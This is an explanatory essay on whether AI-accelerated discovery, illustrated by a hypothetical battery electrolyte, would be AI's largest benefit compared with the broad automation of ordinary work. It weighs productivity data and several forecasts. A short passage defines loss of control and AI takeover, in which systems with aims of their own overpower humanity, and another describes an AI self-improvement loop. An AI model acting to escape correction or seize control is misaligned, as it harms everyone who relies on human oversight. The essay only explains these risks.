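# Effect of AI-accelerated scientific discovery on long-run technological trajectories

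## What faster discovery and a long-run technological trajectory mean

AI-accelerated discovery means scientific or technical findings that people reach sooner because artificial intelligence (AI) does or directs part of the research. Chemists use AI to screen millions of candidate materials, biologists use it to predict the shapes of proteins, and engineers are connecting it to robots that mix, heat and measure samples with little human help. A long-run trajectory is the path of humanity's technology and well-being over centuries or longer, including when and how that path ends. Economists and philosophers disagree about how much this path would change if discovery sped up, and about whether that change would be AI's largest benefit. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because "discovery" can mean either a promising entry in a database or a product in a hundred million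 cars, which are separated by decades of work.

### From a prediction to a product

E-7 is a hypothetical solid electrolyte. An electrolyte is the part of a battery through which charged atoms travel from one electrode to the other. Most batteries today use a liquid electrolyte, which can burn. A solid one might be safer and allow a lighter battery.

Work on E-7 begins on a computer. A program generates candidate materials by swapping elements in known crystal structures, a machine-learning model estimates which would be stable, and slower physics calculations check those for the properties a battery needs. AI shortens this step more than any other. In *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) narrowed 32.6 million candidates to 23 in under 80 hours.

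A chemist then has to make the predicted material. The calculation gives its composition and structure but not a recipe, and an attempt may produce something else. When Chen and colleagues tried to make three of their predicted compounds, they got a crystal that chemists already knew. Automated laboratories help by trying more recipes in a week than a person can.

Battery materials are first tested in coin cells, discs the size of a watch battery, where they look better than they would in a commercial battery. *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* (Frith, Lacey and Ulissi, 2023) compares a typical coin cell with the cell in a Volkswagen ID.3 electric car. The coin cell's negative electrode has more than ten times the capacity of its positive one, whereas in the car's cell the two nearly match. The spare lithium in the coin cell can hide losses that would ruin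 a commercial battery. A finished product also has to meet 15 to 20 requirements at once, as the materials scientist Matthew McDowell told UPI in *Tough science market demands make better batteries an elusive goal*, while a laboratory breakthrough usually concerns one or two. The trade publication The Assay reports estimates from the Joint Center for Energy Storage Research of one to two years to synthesise a new class of material, two to five to prove it in a half cell, and two to five more for laboratory-scale cells. AI can choose better tests and spot failures early, but a test of ageing takes as long as the ageing does unless a model can predict the outcome from early results and the customer trusts the prediction.

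Many materials never get past scale-up. The battery researcher Greg Offer estimates that each tenfold rise in production takes about three years, though he calls this a crude rule that does not fit everything. By that rule, E-7 would need 15 years to go from the 10 grams behind a research paper to one tonne, and another 15 to reach 100,000 tonnes a year. Part of the difficulty is physical. *The Future of Computing for Materials Science Challenges* (2026) describes a battery material with excellent energy density that fails early because large-scale production introduces disorder, which changes how the material degrades. Raw material supply also sets limits, and computation alone cannot open new mines. One family of solid electrolytes contains lanthanum, and Frith and colleagues estimate that world lanthanum output could support about 200 gigawatt-hours of such batteries a year, less than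 half the battery capacity the world bought in 2021. E-7 would face a similar limit if it contained lanthanum.

A car maker must then qualify the cell, which means checking that it is fit for a particular vehicle. Suppliers test hundreds of early prototypes and later tens of thousands of near-final cells, and the customer expects fewer than ten defective cells in a million. An early laboratory project costs perhaps $10,000 to $100,000, while building up cell production and getting the first vehicle onto the production line costs $1 billion to $10 billion. AI can help at this stage too. A battery factory can generate up to 10 billion data points a day, according to *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), and models that analyse those data can find faults and make it quicker to troubleshoot a new chemistry.

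The same report puts the average time from invention to first sale at over 30 years for energy technologies such as air conditioning, solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, with another 20 years to mass uptake. The Assay gives only 10 to 20 years for a new battery material to go from discovery to wide commercial use. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a material that fits into an existing kind of cell depends on fewer other developments than a whole new technology does. Both describe a period when AI played little part in the process.

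So far the gains have come mostly at the start of the sequence. Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) say in *Born-Qualified* that researchers now discover energy materials 10 to 100 times faster than before, yet the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion. If E-7 would have taken twenty years to reach its first buyer, three of them spent searching, then a search a hundred times faster would still leave a wait of about seventeen years. The remaining steps are the bottleneck, an input that limits progress however plentiful the others are. To ease part of this bottleneck, Spurgeon and colleagues propose giving the search software the manufacturing constraints from the outset, so that it excludes materials no factory could make. This would save years in the later steps, but nobody has yet shown how many.

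### Sooner, in another order, or never otherwise

Suppose AI brings E-7 to market in 2045 instead of 2060. If every other technology and institution also develops fifteen years earlier, history follows the same path, but sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this shift of the whole path an advancement.

AI would accelerate some fields more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the largest gains where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. Human deliberation, legislation and court proceedings would speed up least. Technologies would therefore arrive in a different order, and the order matters. For example, if light, cheap batteries arrived ten years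 before any good defence against small drones, the decade between them would be more dangerous than if the defence came first.

Timing can also affect whether a technology is ever adopted. Frith and colleagues describe how a new cell design can miss its chance. Its developers promise a lower cost than the existing cell, but production slips by some years, and by then steady improvement has made the existing cell cheaper than the promised cost. An E-7 that is ready in 2045 might therefore find buyers, even if it would find none in 2060.

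The boldest claim for AI, that it will find things people would never have found, is hard to establish. The unexplored space is certainly large. The IEA reports that chemists have made less than 0.01% of possible perovskites, a family of crystals that could give cheaper solar cells, and *Agentic AI and Machine Learning for Accelerated Materials Discovery and Applications* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 10^60 possible carbon-based molecules. But given enough centuries, people might stumble on much of what matters, provided that civilisation lasts and that an adequate early solution does not end the search. Evidence that AI found something quickly usually shows only that AI found it sooner than people would have.

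### Three ways to count the benefit

The easiest measure is output, the goods and services an economy produces, valued at the prices people pay. Cheaper batteries raise output because the same money buys more transport and storage.

Human well-being is broader than economic output, which tracks it only loosely. If E-7 lets a village clinic replace its diesel generator, patients breathe cleaner air and vaccines stay cold, but the national accounts may show little except lower fuel sales.

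The value of the whole future covers everyone who will ever live, and Ord's essay *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents it as the area under a curve of value over time. The three measures can rank the same inventions differently. Getting E-7 fifteen years early greatly increases output and well-being for the people alive in those years, but the gain is small relative to the value of the whole future unless it also changes what comes later. A technology that prevents one civilisation-ending pandemic may add almost nothing to output in an ordinary year and still add more to the value of the whole future than every battery. Philosophers who hold a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of existing people and leaves out people who may never be born, would put far more weight on the fifteen years.

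### Productivity and the rising price of ideas

Economists looking for the effects of research in economic statistics usually look at growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Suppose output and capital both grow 3% in a year, and labour grows 1%. If capital earns a third of income and labour earns two thirds, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity. In a battery plant, this growth would be the extra cells that the same workers and machines produce after somebody finds a better process.

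Total factor productivity is a rough measure of discovery because it also rises when workers move from badly run firms to better ones, even if no one has a new idea. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, attributes most of its past growth in the United States to machines taking over tasks from people. Advocates of research and advocates of ordinary automation can therefore both cite the same growth as evidence.

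The best-known study of what research costs is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less growth on average. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its leading example. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

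In the earlier working paper, Bloom and colleagues (2017) calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip firms and equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers. The industry-wide figure ranges from 8 to 26 depending on how they treat conglomerates and makers of other chips, so 18 is a middle estimate, but research productivity falls in every version. It has fallen similarly in work on crop yields and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

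The title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is easy to misread. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the study, points out that today's chips are some 25 doublings beyond those of the early 1970s, which makes them about 32 million times as dense. On this view, it is no surprise that the next doubling takes more people, since it adds tens of millions of times as many transistors as the first one did. That is a fair objection to the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their accounting still holds, because people measure living standards in percentage growth, and each percentage point has taken more research than the last.

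Research productivity in the whole US economy has fallen by about 5% a year. At that rate, effective research effort has to double roughly every 14 years just to keep growth at its current rate. A tenfold increase from AI would offset about 45 years of decline, or fewer if AI researchers used up the easier ideas faster. Even a very large increase in research effort could therefore go mostly into maintaining growth, and a lasting acceleration would need effort that keeps multiplying.

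### Narrow models, agents and runaway growth

These arguments involve two kinds of AI. One is the narrow scientific model, which does a single job. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and the models that screened for E-7 estimate the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Neither selects research questions or flags odd results.

A general AI agent, usually built around a large language model, receives a goal and works out the steps. If asked for a better electrolyte, it might read the literature, pick candidates, call a narrow model to score them, send instructions to a laboratory robot, interpret the measurements and change its plan. The line between narrow models and general agents is blurred in practice. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) traces a progression from bulk screening, through statistical methods that use the results so far to pick the next experiment, to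 laboratories that choose and run experiments unaided, and finally to agents. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) proposes combining language models with narrow ones in a single system. The distinction still matters for risk, because an agent that can plan and run chemistry research has many of the skills that AI research requires, whereas a protein predictor is of no use for designing a better protein predictor.

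An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in AI capability from AI systems improving AI. In a 2025 paper published by the research nonprofit Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe a loop in which AI that can carry out the whole cycle of AI development builds more capable AI, which does the same work even faster. A technology explosion is a separate event in which many fields make decades of progress in a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring "a century's worth of progress in a decade" even without that loop.

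Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that act against their wishes. In the extreme case, AI takeover, systems with aims of their own become able to overpower humanity.

Some people who expect AI to match human scientists argue that faster discovery will be its largest benefit, because cures and materials that would have taken generations would come within years. Some economists disagree, arguing that research accounts for only part of economic growth and that AI will do more good by taking over ordinary work throughout the economy. Ord and other philosophers who study the long-term future argue that when discoveries arrive matters much less than whether civilisation survives and what kind of future it settles into. Others think the speed itself is dangerous, since research that yields medicines can also yield weapons, and both may come faster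 than people can learn to handle them.

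## The case that scientific discovery will be AI's largest benefit

The basic reason for ranking discovery first among AI's benefits is that it can give people things money can't buy today, such as a treatment that stops Alzheimer's disease, whereas automating existing work gives them more of what they can already buy. Later generations also inherit what is discovered. The heads of three leading AI companies have all made similar arguments, though their firms would profit if others believed them.

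Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, makes the largest claim. *Google's Hassabis* (Crouse, 2025) reports that he told The Guardian AI would bring change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". In February 2026 he predicted a "new golden era of discovery" and "radical abundance" after a turbulent decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026). He repeated the comparison with the Industrial Revolution in a talk, an account of which Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June. A Fortune (2026) article on Google's scientific projects is more guarded and describes progress as uneven because many scientists lack resources and infrastructure.

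Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that systems with novel insights might arrive in 2026 (Digital Watch, *Sam Altman predicts AI will discover new ideas*). Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025) reports that the company expects small discoveries in 2026 and major ones by 2028. In January, OpenAI (2026) explained why this matters: new medicines and industries come from new knowledge, yet only about 0.1% of the world's people identify as scientists. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) opened instead with electricity reaching rural America in the 1920s, where the gains came from pumps, refrigerators and radios spreading to ordinary homes. That comparison fits the case for automation better than the case for discovery, but an opening analogy is weak evidence that Altman has changed his mind.

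None of this amounts to an argument. "Ten times bigger" has no unit, and a forecast of major discoveries depends on what counts as major.

### Amodei's argument from biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the fullest argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks what would happen in the five to ten years after somebody builds what he calls powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he again defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, which Amodei says would work at 10 to 100 times the speed of a person.

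How much such a system would speed up science depends on what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. A marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of an input when the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from more thinking. In biology Amodei names three main limits:

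- **The speed of the physical world.** Cell cultures take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies of people often take years.
- **Data.** Biologists have plenty of measurements but few that isolate one cause from the thousands of others at work.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Human metabolism has so many interacting parts that it is hard to change one predictably. In chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially, even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only a little.

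Human rules and habits also limit progress once a drug reaches clinical trials. Amodei expects all these limits to be severe at first and then to ease, because AI can find ways around some of them. It might devise a test on cells that replaces a test on live animals. He therefore rejects both the idea that AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

His estimate for biology starts from the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, together arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most of these are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.

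He then guesses that more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. One reason is that the same few people often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Another is that many could have been made earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects have also often been small and poorly regarded, so money was apparently not the main constraint.

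This evidence is suggestive but has gaps. Scientists who have made one great discovery get better laboratories and students, which helps them make the next. The CRISPR example was also chosen in hindsight, without counting the odd findings about bacteria that looked just as promising but led nowhere.

Amodei believes that many, perhaps most, of these discoveries are independent, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time. A tenfold speedup would then bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". This estimate assumes that the rest of biology keeps up. If the enabling discoveries account for half of progress and speed up tenfold while the rest does not speed up, biology as a whole moves 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, which is still remarkable but near the bottom of his range.

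Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the first implies an average of at least 100 years of progress per year. The two positions are compatible because experiments delay the first results but can run in parallel. Suppose a treatment needs four rounds of experiments, each building on the last and taking at least six months. No amount of intelligence could finish it in one year, but a thousand such treatments could be tested side by side and all be ready after two years. That would require much more laboratory space, unless AI also cut the number of experiments needed for each discovery.

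Amodei argues that clinical trials, which seem the obvious obstacle, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect size, so a drug five times as effective needs about one twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. If each drug were delayed by about a year and many were developed at once, he thinks there would be time for the few attempts that a good treatment usually takes. But a smaller trial does not always end sooner. A drug against ageing may take decades to show its full effect, and Amodei accepts that researchers would need a faster way to test one.

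In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei still writes that biomedicine "will likely be the source of AI's biggest humanitarian benefits", but he gives regulation more weight than before. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory system, so a decade leaves time for only one complete attempt. He warns that AI will overload the system unless it is reformed. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, so that companies can use such methods as soon as they work.

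Both essays draw their detailed case from biology. The 2024 essay mentions energy and manufacturing only in a list of other applications, and the 2026 essay names energy and materials science before turning to drugs. Some of Amodei's reasons do not transfer easily to other fields. He notes that medicine has an unusually good record of getting inventions into use; the record for batteries is much worse.

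### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar figure for technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution working remotely. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year, an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, which gives the ratio of 600 that they quote.

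While AI does only a small part of the world's research, even 25-fold growth in AI research effort changes the total very little. After parity, the point at which AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that human researchers do, total research effort grows almost as fast as AI effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says parity is likely within two decades.

The conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped getting bigger by the time of parity and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Over the following decade, algorithms still become 10,000 times as efficient, and computing power for running models grows 1,000-fold. Research effort therefore grows ten-million-fold, or about fivefold a year. In the aggressive scenario it grows 25-fold a year.

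Progress does not rise in proportion to effort. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and the easier ideas go first. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent both effects in one equation:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated research, so ten times the effort multiplies the growth rate by 5.6. The exponent −2.4 makes further growth harder as technology advances. It comes from work by Bloom and colleagues on how ideas are becoming harder to find.

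In this model, when research effort grows 4% a year, technology eventually grows 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). Fitting a century of that progress into ten years requires a rate ten times as high. Effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at the start, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10, and then grow 40% a year to keep pace with the rising difficulty of research. The total increase over the decade would be about 620-fold. In the conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold, which by the paper's calculation would bring more than 300 years of progress.

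Research also takes hands and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a weight of 70% and physical inputs a weight of 30%, and then holding the physical inputs fixed. They round the requirement up to a 10,000-fold increase in thinking. The conservative scenario still exceeds it by a factor of a thousand. (One passage puts the growth in that scenario at ten billion instead of ten million, but the argument does not need the larger number.)

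AI growth could therefore fall well short of the forecast, since 2.5-fold growth a year would be enough. The result depends far more on how quickly the returns to extra thinking fall. In the equation above, leaving aside rising difficulty, each tenfold increase in effort multiplies the growth rate. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a different rule, under which each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. This could happen if AI researchers quickly did everything they could do in parallel and then had to wait for experiments that must be run in sequence.

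Under that rule, each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points to annual growth. A ten-million-fold increase therefore raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, about 13 times the starting rate, but only at the end of the decade. If effort climbs steadily, growth averages about 10.6% over the ten years, which equals about 70 years of progress at the starting rate. The true figure would be lower because the footnote's rule also ignores the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that on this rule the case "no longer seems clear".

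Past data cannot show which rule is right. Bloom and colleagues assumed the exponent of 0.75 because duplicated work and rising difficulty are hard to tell apart in the data. Their data cover a 23-fold rise in research effort, and the conservative scenario extends the pattern to a ten-million-fold rise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect a century of progress in a decade despite slow experiments. AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the best experiment. It could also be better suited to a problem than any person. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to produce what AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, did in one year. They add that laboratory methods reveal details that matter for drugs and that AlphaFold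 misses.

They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields. The world might get a century of progress from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology even if medicine did not advance. This is reasonable as a forecast of technological change, but it weakens the link to human benefit, because a century of progress in mathematics does little for a person with cancer unless some of it leads to a treatment.

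### What one new material can change

Amodei's point about enabling discoveries also applies to materials. Materials limit, for example, how much voltage a chip can withstand and how much energy a kilogram of battery can hold. Good design brings a device closer to these limits, but a new material can raise them for every device that uses it.

A battery like the hypothetical E-7 would improve electric cars and, if light enough, might make short electric flights practical. A semiconductor that wasted less power as heat would improve chargers, motors and electricity grids. A better catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up, might let factories make fertiliser with less energy. Superconductors carry current without resistance, but the known ones need deep cooling or enormous pressure. One that worked in ordinary conditions would make it cheaper to run the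 powerful magnets that medical scanners and many fusion reactor designs depend on.

Some of these gains feed back into research. Better semiconductors make better computers and detectors, which help scientists in other fields. Amodei suggests that advances in materials could improve medical implants. MacAskill and Moorhouse list transistor radios, digital computers, mobile phones, the internet and solar power separately among the achievements of the past century, but all of them now rely on semiconductors, so valuing them one by one could miss how much they depend on a single class of materials.

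Solar panels are a good historical case. Between 1976 and 2025, their price per watt fell more than 200-fold, and the world's installed capacity grew more than 100,000-fold. In 1976, panels were so expensive that they made sense mainly where other power was hard to get, such as on satellites. They are now cheap enough to supply whole grids, and cheap electricity lowers the cost of almost everything that runs on it.

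The same case shows why discovery alone may not be enough. Solar panels existed in 1976, but most of their effect on the economy came later, as they became cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price fell by about 20% with each doubling of capacity, which suggests that manufacturers learned a great deal by making panels. If AI had found the material ten years earlier but had not sped up that learning, the world would have had cheap solar power at most ten years sooner.

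For this reason, the case for materials depends on what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. In their simplest example, a set of factories can copy itself in two years, and three quarters of the factories make copies. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. Producing a new material on that scale could bring its cost down in a few years. But an industrial explosion requires capable robots as well as capable AI scientists, along with permits, mines and power stations.

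### What would have to be true

For scientific discovery to be AI's largest benefit, AI would have to do the whole job of research. Amodei stresses that he means a virtual biologist who invents methods and directs experiments, and he thinks sceptics wrongly picture a tool that analyses other people's data. If people still had to choose the questions and check the answers, their speed would still partly limit the pace of research. The returns to extra thinking would also have to fall slowly enough for an enormous increase in it to matter, and some of the fastest progress would have to come in fields that directly affect people's lives, such as medicine and energy.

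For discovery to be AI's largest benefit, its gains would have to exceed those from the same AI's other uses. A system that can replace a biologist can probably replace an accountant, so faster discovery and the automation of ordinary work would arrive at roughly the same time. Economists who credit most past growth to machines taking over tasks would expect automation to contribute more than faster discovery. Amodei is more confident that AI can invent fundamental technologies than that it can speed up economic growth or reduce inequality, because economies involve many more human constraints.

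Measuring AI's benefits by well-being rather than output also strengthens the case that discovery will be the largest, because national accounts can leave out much of what a cure is worth to the people it saves.

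## The case that automating ordinary work will matter more than research

Most people work in jobs outside research, such as driving, sales, nursing, building and accounting, and American employers pay them about 20 times as much in total as they pay people to do research and development. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett use differences like this to argue that AI would add more to economic growth by doing those jobs than by doing research. They also argue that it will take over much of that work before it takes over research. They accept that an AI used only for research would still be very valuable, and would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth.

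### How much growth has come from research

Erdil and Barnett begin with US labour productivity, the value of what people produce in an hour of work, which grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Roughly half of that growth came from capital deepening, meaning more or better equipment per worker. Total factor productivity grew about 0.8% a year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles these figures, attributes only 0.2 percentage points of that growth to privately funded research.

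For public research, Erdil and Barnett rely on *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which tracked business productivity in the years after Congress changed research budgets. The paper's first version attributed about a quarter of total factor productivity growth, or another 0.2 points, to government research. All research together then accounts for 0.4 points, half of total factor productivity growth but only about a fifth of labour productivity growth. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest to better management, practice on the job and the spread of known methods.

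Proponents of this view find some support in US investment. Capital deepening contributes about five times as much to growth as private research does, and the United States invests in the same ratio, about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research. This support is weaker than it looks because firms invest according to their own expected earnings, so their spending is a poor measure of the benefits to others.

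The growth figures for private research do count those benefits, which economists call spillovers, though a common reply is that they miss them. The bureau explains in *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* that its 0.2 points consist entirely of spillovers. The figure leaves out the direct return to the firm that did the research, which the national accounts treat as income from an asset. In *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the bureau puts that part at 0.1 points a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens have since lowered the public share to about a fifth.

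| Percentage points of growth a year | Epoch AI, 1988–2022 | With later figures, 1987–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Private research, spillovers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Private research, direct return | left out | 0.1 |
| Public research | 0.2 | about 0.2 |
| All research | 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Research as a share of labour productivity growth | about a fifth | about a quarter |

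The corrections raise the share a little but do not change the assumption behind the private figure, which the bureau describes in its *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012). The bureau multiplies each year's increase in the stock of private research by an assumed return of 30%, so a return twice as high would double the 0.2. It chose 30% after reviewing many studies of firms, industries and individual projects. For public research it had much less evidence and assumed 10%, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of 140% to 210% on government research outside defence. Because these estimates differ so much, the total could be far off.

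Capital's contribution is harder to measure. If an engineer designs a better machine and a factory buys it, growth accounting credits the gain to the purchase, as the bureau acknowledges in the same note. Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, counts capital as a source of growth only where it has grown faster than output. In the United States since the 1950s it has not, so he puts its contribution at zero. Of 2 points of annual growth in income per person, Jones attributes 0.7 to a rising share of effort going into research and 0.3 to population growth, which supplies more people to look for ideas, for a total of half of all growth. His split depends on a theory in which ideas drive productivity, and Erdil and Barnett call a similar assumption by Bloom and colleagues unsupported. So research explains somewhere between a fifth and a half of past growth, depending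 mostly on whether the gains from better machines are credited to research or to capital.

Even a small share can go with a very high return. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, divide the lasting gain from a year's research by its cost:

benefit per dollar = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ share of output spent on research

If research causes all growth in income per person, each dollar spent on it returns $13.30. This figure assumes growth of 1.8%, research spending of 2.7% of output and a 5% discount rate, which is the rate at which future income loses value compared with income today. Counting new equipment as a cost of innovation lowers the return to between $4.00 and $8.90. If research caused only a fifth of growth, as Erdil and Barnett estimate, the return before equipment costs would still be about $2.70. These are average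 returns, and the next dollar might earn less. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that built on the same method, concluded that some efforts to speed up innovation were worth paying for, but remained sceptical that this should be society's first priority.

### Where an extra AI worker would add most

Research could contribute a larger share of growth in future than it has in the past. Until now it has depended on people who take decades to train, and AI could remove that limit. Erdil and Barnett reply that anyone who expects the past pattern to reverse needs a reason. One possible reason is that AI might improve itself, but they think self-improvement would probably stall for lack of computing power to run experiments.

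Erdil and Barnett also compare output elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. For American labour the elasticity is about 0.6. They think the figure for research is about a fifth as large, or 0.12. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues assume, its elasticity would be about 0.3, the same as for capital and half the figure for labour.

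However, increasing research labour by 1% takes far fewer workers than increasing all labour by 1%. Suppose a company builds enough AI workers to increase the country's labour by 1%. Spread across the economy, they would raise output by 0.6%. If they all worked in research instead, they would increase research labour by 20%, because research employs only about a twentieth as much labour as the whole economy, measured by pay. With an elasticity of 0.12, that would eventually raise output by about 2.2%, provided that laboratories and equipment grew in proportion.

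With far more AI workers, the ranking can change. If they were equivalent to nine times today's workforce, putting them all into ordinary work would multiply output by about four. Putting them all into research would multiply it by 1.9 with an elasticity of 0.12, but by 4.8 with an elasticity of 0.3. Nobody would put them all into one or the other, and an elasticity measured in today's economy may not hold over so large a range. Still, the first AI researchers could be worth more than the first AI workers in ordinary jobs, even if Erdil and Barnett are right that ordinary work matters more once there are millions of AI workers.

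Companies may not put AI systems to work in research. Erdil and Barnett point out that a firm captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries, while a firm that automates its accounts department keeps most of the savings, at least until its competitors do the same. They therefore expect AI companies to earn more from software that handles ordinary office work than from models that reason like Nobel laureates.

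### Automation and invention depend on each other

If research explains less than half of past growth, some of the rest could come from education and better management rather than automation. Jones and Tonetti study automation directly. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do.

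They then estimate that if machines had improved at their historical rate since 1950 but never taken on a new task, American business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. This figure is provisional. In February 2026 the two economists put automation's share of past economic growth at around half, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks machines took over in which year, a measurement they call "heroic".

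Even if the 87% is right, research can account for more than the remaining 13%. Machines improve because somebody works out how to make them better, and if they had stopped improving in 1950, giving them more tasks would have achieved little. When growth needs both automation and research, most of it can be attributed to either one.

Learning by doing is similar. Erdil and Barnett count it as a source of growth outside research, and it is clearly technological progress. Jones and Summers observe that it usually begins after a new product or process appears. Aircraft makers learned to build airframes more cheaply once engineers had designed them, so the savings could count as a delayed return on the design. But how much manufacturers learn also depends on how much they make, as the long fall in the price of solar panels suggests. Cheap automated labour would let them make more and so learn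 faster.

Barnett has answered critics by distinguishing the value of formal research from the value of technological progress, which also needs power supplies, tools, and people to build and install what laboratories invent. He claims that automating research alone would raise output much less than automating the labour outside it. This is easier to defend than the idea that new technology matters little, but it is also a weaker claim, because cures and new materials could still be AI's greatest benefit even if most of the AI that delivers them is used in factories, warehouses and clinics.

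Broad automation may also take longer to pay off than Erdil and Barnett suggest, because slow human tasks can hold it back just as slow experiments hold back research. Erdil and Barnett think growth could eventually reach ten times today's rate or more. Jones and Tonetti find that if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, because the tasks people still do limit what the whole economy can produce. In their extreme scenario, where every industry automates as computing has, runaway growth begins only around 2060. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects faster growth only after AI does the vast majority of these limiting tasks.

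### Why researchers may be hard to replace

Erdil and Barnett's other main argument is that an AI able to automate science could already do most other jobs. They argue that research takes not only reasoning but also hands, specialised equipment, cooperation with colleagues and the ability to keep a long project on course. Many people instead picture a scientist as somebody who mostly thinks, and expect an AI that reasons well to automate science before it automates shops and offices.

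Their main example is the medical scientist. They took 14 tasks from O*NET, an American survey of what people do in their jobs, and judged which an AI could perform with language, logic and mathematics alone. They chose six, including writing papers, applying for grants and advising doctors. The other eight included preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. Only one of the five tasks that the survey ranks as most important, standardising drug doses and manufacturing procedures, was among the six.

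These labels are guesses, as Erdil and Barnett say, and some look arbitrary. They decided that reasoning was enough for conferring with health departments, but not for planning and directing a study of a disease or for developing research methods. Changing those last two labels would raise the number of tasks that need only reasoning to eight out of 14. The survey also ranks tasks by importance, which is a poor guide to how much time each one takes or how much it delays the others.

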